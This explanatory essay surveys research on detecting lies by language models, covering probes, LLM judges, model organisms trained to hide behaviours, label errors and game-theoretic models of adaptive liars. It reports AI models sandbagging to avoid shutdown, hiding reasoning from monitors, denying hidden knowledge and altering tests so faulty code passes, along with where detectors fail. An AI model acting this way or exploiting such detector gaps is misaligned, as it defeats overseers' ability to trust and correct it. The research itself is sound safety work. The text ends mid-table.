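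Nobody fully understands why this works. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the classifier's score closely tracks how likely the model is to lie in its next answers, so it may detect a readiness to lie more than the lie itself. It can raise a false alarm when a model has been told to lie but hasn't yet, and it can miss a lie if the user has since told the model to be truthful. The score stayed low when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, so the classifier isn't simply checking facts.

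The third detector, here called the reply probe, was developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes how to train it:

1. Take a short factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and cut off the end so that the text doesn't yet show whether it is true.
2. Insert the sentence as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
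3. Record the model's activations at one layer as it processes the sentence.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.

Both copies of the sentence contain the same words, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changes the model's internal state. To check a new reply, the researchers average the probe's scores for each token.

Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe uses a follow-up question instead. They instructed a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a famous city is in. They then asked whether it had lied in its last message, and trained the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, lowered the median balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79.

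### The 96% result and its correction

The reply probe attracted attention in February 2025, when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained the probe on simple sentences like the one about the whale, then tested it on more realistic deception by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. They reported an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, and a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

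When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe in 2026 and corrected the threshold discrepancy described earlier, its recall on a collection of role-play lies, meaning the share of lies it caught, fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. A recall of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 1% would still give a balanced accuracy of 0.86. But the researchers measured that 1% rate on ordinary requests, such as for advice or a summary, and it may be higher for honest replies in unusual situations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports, for example, that this kind of probe often flags harmless fiction.

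### Instructed lies and trained lies

Most tests of AI lie detectors use models that lie because someone has instructed or pressured them to. Cooney and colleagues compared these lies with those of models that learned to lie in training.

For the instructed lies, the researchers paired trivia questions with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that led the model to lie, through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The researchers tested 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The judge did best, with a median balanced accuracy of about 0.95.

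For the trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours. One behaviour was inventing academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another was deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. To train a model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour, collected the model's replies under those instructions, and had another model tidy up the replies. They then trained the model on these replies without the instructions, so that it behaved as if it still had them.

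The researchers then asked the models about their hidden behaviour. Two of the seven behaviours were to treat every user as a woman or as a man. When one of these models translated a sentence into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. When asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and replied that it had no information. The test also included questions the models could answer honestly, such as whether they knew the user's age.

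The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. Those for instructed lies differ from the study's separate results for the two Qwen models before they were trained to lie, where the two probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95 and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.76 and 0.80. By that comparison, the probes lost more accuracy and the classifier lost less, but all three still did far worse on trained lies. The researchers trained the detectors separately for each model organism, so the drop didn't come from using a detector built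 for another model.

The judge did better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. This gives an advantage to a judge that reads the reasoning, and the judge might do much worse on a model that never wrote down what it was hiding.

To find out why the other detectors failed, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions directly, without training it to follow them. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so its poor result on the trained models probably came from the training. The reply probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were at chance even on this model (0.50 and 0.51), so they failed at least partly because of the kind of lie. They had caught wrong answers to trivia questions but could not catch a model that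 denied knowing something about the user.

### Lies of a new kind

As part of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie can recognise others. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings that give models a reason to lie. In one setting, the model learns that it will be shut down if its chess rating gets too high, then chooses a bad move and defends it as its best. In another, the model sees example questions in which the correct answer is always marked with a star. It then picks a wrong answer because it is starred, but doesn't mention the star in its explanation.

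They then fine-tuned (trained further) models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether a conversation contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining more types of lie eliminated the difference between the two groups.

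Detectors sometimes worked on lies they had not been trained on. One trained on models that falsely denied being able to interpret pictures made of text characters also recognised the deliberately bad chess moves, where the model likewise pretends to be less capable than it is. But detectors trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie hardly ever recognised deliberate underperformance.

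Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, had already shown a similar pattern. It contains lies and honest replies by open-weight models in six settings, chosen to vary the model's reason for lying and what it lies about. In the simplest setting, the model is told to lie about basic facts and does so. In another, it has to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In two others, a user reveals a harmful aim, and the model either picks a wrong answer or falsely says that it doesn't know. Existing detectors often performed close to chance, especially when nothing in the conversation indicated that the model was lying.

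Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on the simple factual lies from Liars' Bench. When the classifiers had full access to activations and all the training data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of the same kind but 0.67 on other kinds. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC fell by 0.18 for the model's false claims about itself and by 0.49, to chance level, for deliberately wrong answers to a user with a harmful aim.

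More training examples or more types of input could make the classifiers less accurate. For most of the new lie types, a classifier that used activations became less accurate once it had more than about 560 training examples, although it kept improving on the original type. On the deliberately wrong answers, classifiers given only the text and a summary of the word probabilities did better than those also given activations. A classifier with more information about one kind of lie has more chances to learn details found only in that kind.

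The scores can also be systematically wrong. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on invented and truthful answers from other collections, then tested them on four Liars' Bench settings using a model from the French company Mistral. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.47. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the AUROC was only about 0.14, so an honest reply got a higher score than a lie about 86% of the time. The activations contained useful information, but the probe's scores were reversed. An operator could correct them only if they knew in advance that this kind of lie reversed the scores. More complicated probes did not help overall. A probe trained on half of the examples from each setting and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, though it used activations from after a follow-up question instead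 of during the reply.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, researchers trained 2,000 versions of the reply probe on a small Gemma model, varying the instructions, the factual sentences, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and the choice of sentences for only 2.5%. Replacing the general instruction to be deceptive with one about exaggeration or concealment could therefore change the results substantially.

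But no single instruction worked well everywhere. Across ten collections of deceptive replies, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best alternative set gave 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each collection raised the average to 0.80, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. They therefore also generated examples of 16 types of deception and tested a probe designed for each type. The matching probe beat the original on 12 types, but was among the three best for only eight.

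Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found an even larger gap. He trained separate probes on instructed factual lies, on role-play and on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. On the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters), each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of lie, but the average AUROC on the other two kinds was about 0.42.

This table compares the AUROC in these experiments:

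| Experiment | Same kind of lie | Other kinds of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | 0.99 or more on nine of ten collections | 0.69 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Kumar, 27-billion-parameter model | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The experiments used different models, detectors and lies, but some shared test data, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The gap appears in all of them, though its size varies a great deal.

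### Why do detectors fail on new kinds of lie?

One explanation is that detectors learn to recognise the training situation rather than the lies themselves. If every lie in a training set was instructed, a detector can do very well by recognising the effects of the instruction. Kumar found direct evidence of this. When he told a model to lie about a fact, it gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. His probe gave these answers much the same scores as real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups. The probe had learned to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied.

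This would explain why Goyal and colleagues saw the smallest drop in performance on Llama when the new lies also came from models instructed to deceive. It also fits Hopkins and colleagues' finding that their detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface.

If this explanation is right, more varied training data should help, and Kumar found that it sometimes does. He had models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and Shakespeare. Probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on the 27-billion-parameter model. After he added four of the styles to the training data, their average AUROC on the other four was 0.98.

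However, a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues trained on several kinds of lie together, but this didn't improve results on other kinds. Cooney and colleagues also trained the reply probe on more varied pairs of instructions. This made it better on some models and worse on others, and the median balanced accuracy fell slightly.

The other main explanation, which Smith and colleagues raised as a possibility, is that different kinds of lie have little in common inside the model. An operator would then need a separate detector for each kind. The better results from matched probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* support this explanation. A check by Kumar also supports it. He suspected that his probes might be failing because each kind of lie was easiest to detect at a different layer, but retraining them at the best layer for the new kind of lie didn't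 help.

Kumar also argues that lies don't correspond to a single direction in a model's activations (one weighted sum of them that is higher for lies), because a probe that used only the dimension along which the activations varied most had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80. But that dimension need not be the one most closely related to lying. His logistic regression on all the activations also uses one weighted sum, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The failure to transfer is better evidence that different lies leave different traces.

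Some experiments suggest that lies have common features. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probes for exaggeration, evasion, forgery, white lies and two other types of lie gave very similar scores to the same replies. In *Rift*, a probe trained on one model recognised lies by two models from other families, and probes trained on role-play lies recognised lies in a bluffing game. A probe trained only on English separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the models in *Rift* were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them were lying on instruction. The probes may therefore have recognised an instruction to deceive, as Kumar's did.

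Both explanations can be true. A detector may learn to detect the effects of an instruction because they are the easiest difference to learn, even if lies also share a deeper sign. To test whether such a sign exists, researchers would need to train a detector on many kinds of lie that have different causes and few surface features in common. If the detector still failed on new kinds, a shared sign would look less likely. Experiments so far have used too few kinds of lie to settle the question.

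Kumar also ruled out the possibility that the probe was simply measuring uncertainty. Earlier research had found that models are less certain of their next word when they lie, but when he removed the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.004.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some statements labeled as lies may not be lies. For example, the model that followed the star may have had no access to the real reason for its choice and given a plausible one without knowing it was false. A detector could then fail because there was no lie to find. Such mislabeling is one of several problems with the labels in these tests.

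### Are more capable models easier to catch?

If better models were also better liars, detection would become harder with each generation. Wang and colleagues found an early hint of this in 2025, when a version of the reply probe did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. But with a single model, they could not tell whether its capability was the reason.

Cooney and colleagues found the opposite trend across their 31 models. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. They measured detector performance by balanced accuracy on instructed lies, and capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The rank correlations between the two were between 0.41 and 0.71, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For example, the reply probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on a small Qwen model and 0.91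 on GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models in the test.

There were many exceptions. On Gemma 4 31B, the reply probe scored 0.95 but the did-you-lie probe only 0.68. The judge's results seem to depend on whether a model writes out its reasoning as well as on how capable it is. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B had the same capability score, but the judge scored 0.53 on Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, and 0.85 on Qwen, which can. A wrong trivia answer alone gives the judge little basis for telling a lie from a mistake.

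Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model's internal record of its honesty may become easier to read as the model becomes more capable. Capable models might also simply lie more consistently when told to, which would give the detectors clearer examples. The trend covers only instructed lies, and the same detectors failed on lies that two fairly capable models had been trained to tell. The models in the test were also not asked to hide their lies from the judge in their written reasoning.

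More capable models are also better at detecting lies. Hopkins and colleagues asked models with no special training whether a conversation contained a lie. The smallest models performed near chance, and Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and how the researchers asked. Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, better than the fine-tuned detectors did even on familiar lies. Some of these conversations were easy to judge because they contained an explicit order to lie, which a judge with full information could read.

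Models of all sizes did better when the researchers asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when they asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when asked about itself, and that asking about another AI avoids this. A developer using a model to check its own answers might therefore get better results by presenting them as another AI's.

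## How far can a measured accuracy be trusted?

Researchers score a lie detector by comparing its verdicts with labels that mark which statements were lies. Each label depends on an inference about what the speaker believed. If that inference is wrong, the detector can lose credit for a correct verdict or gain credit for a mistaken one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception by AI systems. They describe three ways a label can be wrong.

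### Reflex or strategy?

A model can mislead someone out of habit, without planning to. One example from Smith and colleagues is a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which then made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect.

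The model may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have learned to write harshly about some nationalities because this earned a reward. Smith and colleagues think a learned habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way. A test that labelled the summaries as strategic deception might penalise a detector for correctly finding no plan to deceive.

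Researchers can test whether a behaviour is a habit by changing what the model believes about its audience. For example, they could tell the loan model that nobody will check its summaries for mentions of nationality. If it still used critical language as a substitute for those mentions, that would suggest a habit. Each behaviour needs its own test, and the result means little if the model doesn't believe what the researchers tell it.

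### Role-play or lie?

Chatbots are usually trained to be honest, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage lying. In one scenario from MASK, a 2025 benchmark that measures how readily models lie, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a face that betrayed nothing.

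Under MASK's rules, this reply is dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the instructions. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction, and a novelist does not lie by writing a character who lies. They asked several Google models whether such instructions were likely to appear in real use. All except Gemma found most types of MASK scenario much less plausible than instructions from real users. When asked to guess the instruction writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI researcher for the MASK scenarios, but seldom for the real instructions. However, a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

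A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench setting, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, which would defeat the purpose of fooling him. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably compromising between refusing and obeying, though it may have tried to deceive him and failed to hide it. Liars' Bench has since toned down the prompt.

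### Prompts that change what a model believes

Tests that count a contradictory answer as a lie assume, as noted earlier, that the model's belief doesn't change with the context.

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen, and only convincing contrary evidence or prompts like those used to bypass a model's safety rules changed its answer. By contrast, after a MASK scenario, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. Instructing it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, so Gemini probably wasn't just following instructions stubbornly. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest error, but a comparison with its usual answer would label it a lie.

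Researchers can normally find out what a model believes by asking the same question in several ways. This doesn't work if the model lies consistently, because it will give the false answer each time. Researchers then have to rely on its answers in other contexts, where its beliefs may be different.

Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because they know roughly what the animal wants. A hungry dog that runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. If a chatbot only talks, they also have no separate actions to compare with its words.

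### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found that each leaves at least part of the difficulty in place.

Researchers can test for lies instead of strategic deception, as most of the experiments in the previous section did. This avoids judging the speaker's intentions, but the label still depends on what the speaker believed, so role-play, changing beliefs and habits remain problems. For example, a model trained into the habit of answering wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may know that its answers to her are false, or it may have learned that the right answers are different for her.

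The chain of thought can also provide labels. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is almost certainly correct. But if a model deceives without writing this down, its response will be labelled honest. A detector could then get a perfect score just by recognising words about deception. Smith and colleagues add that future models may write their plans in a code that people can't read.

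A third approach is to give a model a known belief and then train it to lie about it. Researchers can write many documents about an imaginary world where some claim is true, and train the model on them until it seems to accept the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that this sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims, so researchers still have to check what the model believes. Checking is harder after the model has been trained to hide the belief, because it will no longer state the belief when asked.

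Studying deception that arises without prompting, particularly in AI agents that act as well as talk, avoids some of these problems. If a coding agent alters a test so that its faulty program passes, the change is evidence that it knew the program was faulty. But realistic situations also allow more explanations for the same behaviour. The agent may only be repeating something that training happened to reward. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings, but they were more optimistic about this approach than about conversations designed to make a model lie.

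Finally, developers could train detectors on simple lies and hope they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that this might succeed. But developers would need reliable examples of strategic deception to tell whether it had, and a company is unlikely to halt a product because of a detector it can't check.

### Verifying a belief is itself lie detection

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in testing detectors on hidden beliefs. Before researchers can label a model's denial as a lie, they have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in at least one setting.

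Measured recall therefore applies only to lies that researchers can verify. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those lies but only 20% of the ones they can't verify, and that the two kinds are equally common in real use. Its real recall is 55%, but researchers will measure 90%. They can't measure the 20% because they don't know which of the remaining statements are lies. Cooney and colleagues also suspect that lies one method can expose may be easier for other methods to detect, though nobody has tested this.

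They had used the written reasoning of their own model organisms to select the lies. But they had also trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models might have been repeating it without believing it. They therefore gave the gender and maths models new kinds of task in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. One question, for example, was a maths problem disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund job interview.

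The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of the new cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. A model that firmly held the belief would still not reach 100%, because many of the questions had acceptable answers that didn't use it. Cooney and colleagues reported this check for three of their seven hidden behaviours, so the evidence for the other four is weaker.

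They also reviewed seven earlier families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them:

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of a hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behaviour |
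| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The word never appeared in training, but a learned habit could explain the hints |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to decode it | They follow new instructions, but this could also be a learned habit |
| Soft Trigger | Do worse when the prompt contains a phrase of a certain type | New phrases also work, but the models may have learned to react to the type |
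| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender but deny knowing it | They use the gender in new situations |

The evidence was best for the Gender Secret family, but even there, a model trained to believe that the user was female treated the user as male in 23% of new cases. If a detector fails on models like these, it may have missed their lies, or there may have been no lies to find. A success is just as hard to interpret, because the detector may have recognised a trained habit rather than a lie.

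Many of these developers used Llama 3.3 70B, which seems unreliable at describing its own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four AuditBench behaviours it had never learned, and 17.5–20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate for two Qwen models was at most 2.5%. When a model organism based on Llama denies a hidden behaviour, the denial may therefore be a mistake rather than a lie.

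### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a detector's true accuracy is *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. A verdict matches its label if both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding these gives

measured accuracy = *a* + *e* − 2*ae*.

If the detector is right 95% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 + 0.10 − 0.19 = 0.86. A perfect detector would score 0.90. Wrong labels also make detectors look more alike, because they multiply any difference in accuracy between two detectors by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

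Researchers could correct for wrong labels if they knew the fraction of labels that are wrong, *e*, but they usually don't know it. A measured accuracy of 0.86 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.86 if every label is right, 0.90 if 5% are wrong, 0.95 if 10% are wrong and 1.00 if 14% are wrong.

Error rates of this size are realistic. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled many examples by simple signs, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion. When they had GPT-5 review the examples with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. For "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently because it is told the message is its own, 46% changed. If the new labels are right, a perfect detector would have scored about 0.75 on the old labels overall and 0.54 on self-sycophancy. Some errors arose because models sometimes change their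 answers by chance, and the old labels counted a chance change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

The new labels may also be wrong. On small samples, mostly of ten examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time, and about 80% overall. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

Label errors that aren't random can make a detector look more accurate than it is. A detector that copies every mistake in the labels will score 100%. This may have happened to some extent in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment. The formula also applies to AUROC when there are equal numbers of lies and honest statements, so if 20% of the labels had been wrong at random, no detector could have been expected to score above 0.80. The fine-tuned detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. Either far fewer labels were wrong than the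 comparison with the annotator suggests, or the detectors had learned to predict GPT-5's mistakes.

Cooney and colleagues found errors in a later version of the dangerous-questions setting of Liars' Bench. The questions come from an existing collection, and a model without the usual training to refuse them flagged about 30% as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing correct answer. For replies by Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged the answer key behind 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels. If every flagged label were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies and misclassify 13% of honest replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.765. The checking model makes mistakes, so the real effect may be smaller. In a separate dataset that Wang and colleagues made with the same method, the checking model flagged only one label as outright wrong, and Cooney and colleagues disagreed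 with that assessment.

### How many honest statements does a test need?

Low false positive rates are hard to establish even if every label is right. Suppose a detector flags none of 300 honest statements. If its actual false positive rate were 1%, it would flag none with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%.

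If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* honest statements, researchers can conclude that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000 honest statements with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

Detectors for rare lies need very low false positive rates, as the earlier table showed. Tests of AI lie detectors are often much too small to confirm that a detector's rate is low enough. For instance, Cooney and colleagues' gender test has 80 questions that the models should answer honestly. If each model answered them once and the detector raised no false alarms, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

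The calculation also assumes that the statements are independent and resemble those the detector will be used on. If 30 people make 1,000 honest statements each, the test has 30,000 statements but may give little evidence about the small share of people who always look nervous.

Wrong labels make low error rates even harder to measure. If one in 1,000 supposedly honest statements is really a lie, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers can re-examine the apparent false alarms, but they should check a sample of the apparent successes just as carefully, because otherwise every correction will favour the detector.

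### Ordered lies and confessed lies

Research on human lies has a similar problem. In laboratory studies, a volunteer who denies a staged theft is following instructions, much like a model playing a role. In criminal cases the lies are real, but researchers often rely on confessions to establish who lied. As described earlier, this can make the polygraph look more accurate than it is.

In 1991, Iacono used a thought experiment to show how badly this can go wrong. Honts and Thurber quote it in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). In it, 800 crimes each have one guilty and one innocent suspect, and the polygraph test is no better than tossing a coin. The police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and they don't test the second suspect if the first one fails. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

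- In 400 cases the police test the guilty suspect first. Of these suspects, 200 fail and 40 confess.
- In the other 400 cases they test the innocent suspect first, and 200 pass. The police then test the 200 guilty suspects, of whom 100 fail and 20 confess. Each of these confessions also confirms that the innocent suspect was right to pass.

The police carried out 1,200 tests, and half of the results were wrong. But a study of the confirmed cases would contain only 60 guilty suspects who failed and 20 innocent suspects who passed. All 80 of those results are correct, so the coin toss would appear to be 100% accurate.

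Honts and Thurber, who defend the polygraph, call the assumptions unrealistic. They say the police commonly test every suspect and the confession rate of 20% is arbitrary. In one US Department of Defense programme, over 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions. But a higher confession rate would only increase the number of confirmed cases, and the coin toss would still be right in all of them. Testing every suspect would reduce the bias but not remove it, because the coin toss would be right about all the guilty suspects who confessed and half of the innocent ones, for an apparent accuracy of 75%.

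Their better argument is that researchers can confirm cases without confessions, such as with physical evidence. Honts reported in 1996 that the polygraph was equally accurate in cases confirmed by confession and cases confirmed by other evidence. If that holds generally, confession bias is small in practice. They also cite a review of 215 exonerations involving polygraph tests, in which 44 innocent people had passed before trial and 23 had failed. Like the false confessions described earlier, these cases don't show how accurate polygraphs are in general.

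*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) found that test results correlated with guilt at 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. It also reports that accuracy rose with the motivation of the people tested. But the studies with real consequences were almost all field studies, so the meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of confession bias. Among the experiments, the correlation was 0.66 when volunteers had an incentive and 0.61 when they had none, a difference that could be due to chance. Motivation therefore does not convincingly explain the higher accuracy in the field.

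Confession bias cannot explain the 0.64, because the experimenters knew who was lying. But the polygraph's error rate in real cases is still unknown. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reached this conclusion in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, after reviewing the research published since the National Research Council's report.

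## What happens when the liar adapts to the detector?

A lie detector can become less accurate if liars learn which signs it relies on and stop showing them. Suppose that 60% of liars pause before they answer, but only 20% of honest speakers do. A detector that flags pauses has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. A liar who rehearses his answer pauses only as often as an honest speaker, which lowers his risk of being flagged by 40 percentage points. Rehearsing is therefore worthwhile if the effort is less than 40% as bad for him as being flagged. If half of the liars rehearse, recall falls to 40%. If all of them do, recall falls to 20%, the same as the false positive rate, and the detector is no better than guessing.

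After liars adapt, pauses would probably still be a sign of lying, but a weaker one than before anybody used them to detect lies. If every liar rehearsed to avoid pausing, the operator would have no reason to flag pauses, and liars would then have no reason to rehearse. In what game theorists call an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, some liars would probably rehearse and others would not.

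### Talk that costs nothing

The simplest models of strategic lying have no detector. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", in which a sender gives a receiver a message about something only the sender knows, and a false message carries no extra penalty compared with a true one.

Suppose a job candidate's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The employer wants to estimate it accurately, but the candidate wants an estimate 10 points too high. If the employer believed exact figures, candidates would add 10 points to theirs, so only a vaguer claim can be credible. If the candidate says only "below 30" or "above 30", the employer estimates 15 or 65. A candidate with a skill of exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so she is indifferent. Anyone less skilled prefers to say "below 30", and anyone more skilled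 prefers "above 30". Both messages are therefore honest, although nobody checks them. If candidates wanted estimates 25 or more points too high, the employer could not believe anything they said.

Honesty in this model comes from partly shared interests. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) points out that this honesty doesn't come from any risk of detection or punishment.

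### When lying has a cost

In 2009 the economist Navin Kartik added a cost of lying, such as the effort of fabricating data. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, use a version in which the sender tries to minimise

(*a* − *θ* − *b*)² + *k*(*r* − *θ*)².

Here *θ* is the truth, *r* is what the sender reports and *a* is what the receiver concludes. The sender wants *a* to exceed *θ* by *b*, and *k* measures how heavily lying is penalized.

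Suppose the receiver expects an exaggeration of *d* and subtracts it. Exaggerating slightly more moves the receiver's conclusion closer to the sender's target, a gain proportional to *b*, but adds a penalty for lying proportional to *kd*. The two balance when *d* = *b*/*k*. If the candidate wants 10 extra points and *k* is 2, she exaggerates by 5 points, the employer subtracts 5, and his estimate is correct. She would still do worse by being honest, because he would subtract 5 points from an honest figure too.

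This works only while there is room to exaggerate. If the scale stops at 100, the best candidates all claim 100 and the employer can't tell them apart. Zhang and Zhu call such a range "deceivable", and in their model the employer can investigate candidates in that range and get imperfect evidence.

A detector backed by a penalty works much like a lying cost, since each lie risks the penalty, but raising that cost doesn't always leave the listener better informed. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) considers senders whose language is imperfect, such as a job candidate whose grades may overstate or understate her ability. If she is penalised for departing from the literal record, she exaggerates less but also passes on the errors in her grades, so the employer learns less about her. The employer learns more if the penalty is for causing false beliefs, because she then corrects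 for those errors and, although she exaggerates more, does so predictably. An organisation that punishes literal falsehoods may therefore get less exaggeration without getting better information.

### Playing against an imperfect detector

Pawlick and colleagues add a detector that gives an alarm after some lies and some honest statements. A guessing game illustrates their model. A coin toss decides whether a player hides a token in her left or right hand. She tells her opponent which hand it is in, truthfully or not, and he picks a hand. He wins if he finds the token, and otherwise she wins. The detector gives an alarm after 90% of false statements and 30% of true ones.

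If the opponent always follows the detector, he finds the token 90% of the time when she lies but only 70% of the time when she tells the truth. She would therefore tell the truth and hope for a false alarm. But if she always told the truth, he should ignore the alarm, and then she should lie. In equilibrium she tells the truth 75% of the time, and he ignores one alarm in six, chosen at random. He then finds the token 75% of the time whether she lies or not.

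The equilibrium changes with the detector's threshold:

| Alarms after false statements | Alarms after true statements | Share of her statements that are true | How often he finds the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
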